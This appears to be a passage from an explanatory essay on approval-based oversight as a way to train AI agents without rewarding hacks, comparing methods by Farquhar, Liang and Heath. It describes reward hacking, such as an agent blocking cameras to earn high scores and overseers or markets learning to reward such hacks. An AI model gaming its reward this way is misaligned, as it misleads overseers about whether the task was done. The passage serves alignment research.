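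Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help her complete the task herself. This is also the most restrictive, so they expect developers will often do better by letting her predict how useful the action will be to the agent. Training can wait for her judgement, so she could spend weeks on a difficult case or commission a research team. She could also open a prediction market, but traders who notice a hack may bet that it will score well, and the market would then reward it. Simulated outcomes rank lower, and copying the real outcome into the approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

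The method of Liang and colleagues relies on simulated outcomes, which are risky on this ranking. The risk is smaller in their case because the simulation checks a purchase against facts the chatbot cannot change, and the chatbot does not act again afterwards. The risk would grow if the same method trained an agent through hundreds of actions in a simulated company.

Developers could combine the two ideas by using past outcomes to train the overseer, while leaving the outcome of each new action out of that action's reward. Someone would have to audit how those past outcomes came about. Otherwise the overseer might learn that blocked cameras coincide with high scores and start to approve of blocking them.

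Heath tried something similar in the camera game, using classifiers that drew on recorded attempts to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails also has few chances to hack, so the result doesn't yet show that a learned overseer is safe.
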